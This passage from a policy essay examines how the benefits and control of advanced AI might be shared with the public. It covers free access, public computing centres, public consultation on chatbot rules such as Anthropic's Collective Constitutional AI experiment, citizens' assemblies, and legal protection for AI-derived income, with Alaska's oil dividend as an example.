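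But by then OpenAI's researchers will be using better AI, and more of it. That hardly affects someone who wants help with a tax form, but it is a serious problem if personal AGI is supposed to keep power widely spread, because the company would still have far more computing power than any member of the public.

Cheap access to AGI may not provide a living. Someone whose personal AGI can do an accountant's work can't sell that work to an employer who has the same AGI. People would still gain as consumers, from cheaper advice and better medicine. But to pay the rent, they would need some other income, or computing power they could sell.

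The free version of ChatGPT is so far the closest thing to a universal allowance. As evidence of wide access, OpenAI (2026) says in a statement of its policy priorities that more of its users earn under $100,000 than over it. This is very weak evidence, because nearly everyone in the world earns less than $100,000, and a company could meet that standard with hardly any customers in poor countries. Microsoft's AI Economy Institute estimated that about a quarter of working-age people in richer countries used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with about a seventh in poorer ones. People without reliable electricity or a decent phone can't use even a free AI.

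Governments could also build their own computing centres, giving people computing power that no AI company could switch off. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that included plans for one, to serve researchers, start-ups and community groups. OpenAI lobbied the governor to veto the bill, and he did. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* contrasts this lobbying with the company's current enthusiasm for broad access, but acknowledges that OpenAI may have objected mainly to a state regulating frontier AI. The bill's safety rules were certainly more controversial than its computing centre.

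### Asking the public

In 2016 Altman seemed to want much more than consultation. Tad Friend's New Yorker profile, *Sam Altman's Manifest Destiny*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI was planning a way for "wide swaths of the world" to elect representatives to a new governance board. He added, in stronger language, that if he weren't involved he would ask why these people got to decide what happened to him.

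No such board exists. The Foundation's website lists eight directors, including Altman, a retired general and several business executives, and the public elected none of them. It's a pity that OpenAI never published a plan, because a world election would raise hard questions about who could stand, how to run a vote in a dictatorship, and whether India and China should have a third of the seats. Those difficulties may explain why the idea was never carried out, but they leave Altman's question unanswered.

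AI companies have since asked members of the public about smaller matters. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-documented case, an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. About 1,000 American adults, chosen to be roughly representative of the country, proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes.

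The rules the public favoured overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own, and put more weight on impartiality and on making the chatbot accessible to people with disabilities. The researchers then trained one small model on the public's rules and another on Anthropic's. The two did equally well at language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's rules showed less social bias. So ordinary people can write workable rules for an AI, at least with experts to merge and edit their suggestions. Anthropic later added a principle about disability rights to the rules for Claude 3, but did not adopt the public's rules as a whole.

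OpenAI ran a similar exercise in 2025, when it asked more than 1,000 people in various countries how its models should behave. They mostly agreed with its existing rules, and the company changed some of the rules they disagreed with. It also invited comments on its 2026 policy paper and closed the inbox after about 400 responses.

In all these cases the company chose the question, picked the participants or waited for volunteers, and decided which answers to accept. The questions were mostly about how a chatbot should talk. Nobody asked the 1,000 Americans whether Anthropic should build a stronger model, who should get it first, or where the profits should go.

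Citizens can have more influence when the authorities have to act on their answer. In 2017, Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, 99 people chosen to reflect the population, recommended ending the country's constitutional ban on abortion. Parliament could have ignored the recommendation, but it put the question to a binding referendum, and two-thirds of voters agreed. An AI company could copy part of this by requiring in its bylaws that a randomly chosen panel approve certain changes. For OpenAI, the obvious candidate would be any decision by the Foundation to give up its controlling shares. A panel would be too slow to approve each new model, but a decision about the shares can wait a few months.

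### Income that somebody else can stop

The strongest objection to sharing only the proceeds of AI is that whoever controls the system can change their mind. Workers can strike and customers can go elsewhere, but someone who lives on payments from an AI company has nothing to withhold. The company could cut the payments or attach conditions, such as not joining a protest. Sharing access to AI has the same weakness, as Anthropic's users found when Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline.

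One reply is that people with a legal right to an income don't depend only on goodwill. Pensioners have nothing to withhold either, but a company can't stop paying their pensions just because a new chief executive wants to. Seger and colleagues give a reason to treat income from AI in a similar way. Generative AI draws its value partly from centuries of human writing and art, so a share of the profits can be compensation for that work. If that share is a debt rather than a gift, people can claim it in court.

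Ownership constrains those who control AI even more. If citizens or their governments hold voting shares, a company that wants to stop paying them has to persuade or outvote some of its own owners. Shares can lose value, and a company can dilute them by issuing new ones, but good contracts can limit this, as the California memorandum already does for the Foundation's special shares.

In Alaska, a statute alone did not protect residents' share of the state's oil money. Since 1982 the state has paid every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on that money, under a formula set by statute. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the dividend to help close a budget gap. Opponents sued, and the state's supreme court ruled that the formula did not oblige the state to pay. The next governor won office promising full dividends but struggled to get them through the legislature. Alaskans kept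 a smaller dividend, largely because politicians who cut it still needed their votes.

Alaskans can vote, and Alaska's government depends on them. The reply is weaker if the people in charge of AI become strong enough to ignore courts and elections. A government that wants its citizens to own part of an AI company would therefore get better terms now than after the company becomes indispensable.

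The law already offers less protection to people outside the United States. Neither of the proposed American funds would pay them. The Foundation may, because its purpose is to benefit everyone. The Delaware Department of Justice describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, but only voters in Delaware, which has about one million people, elect the attorney general.
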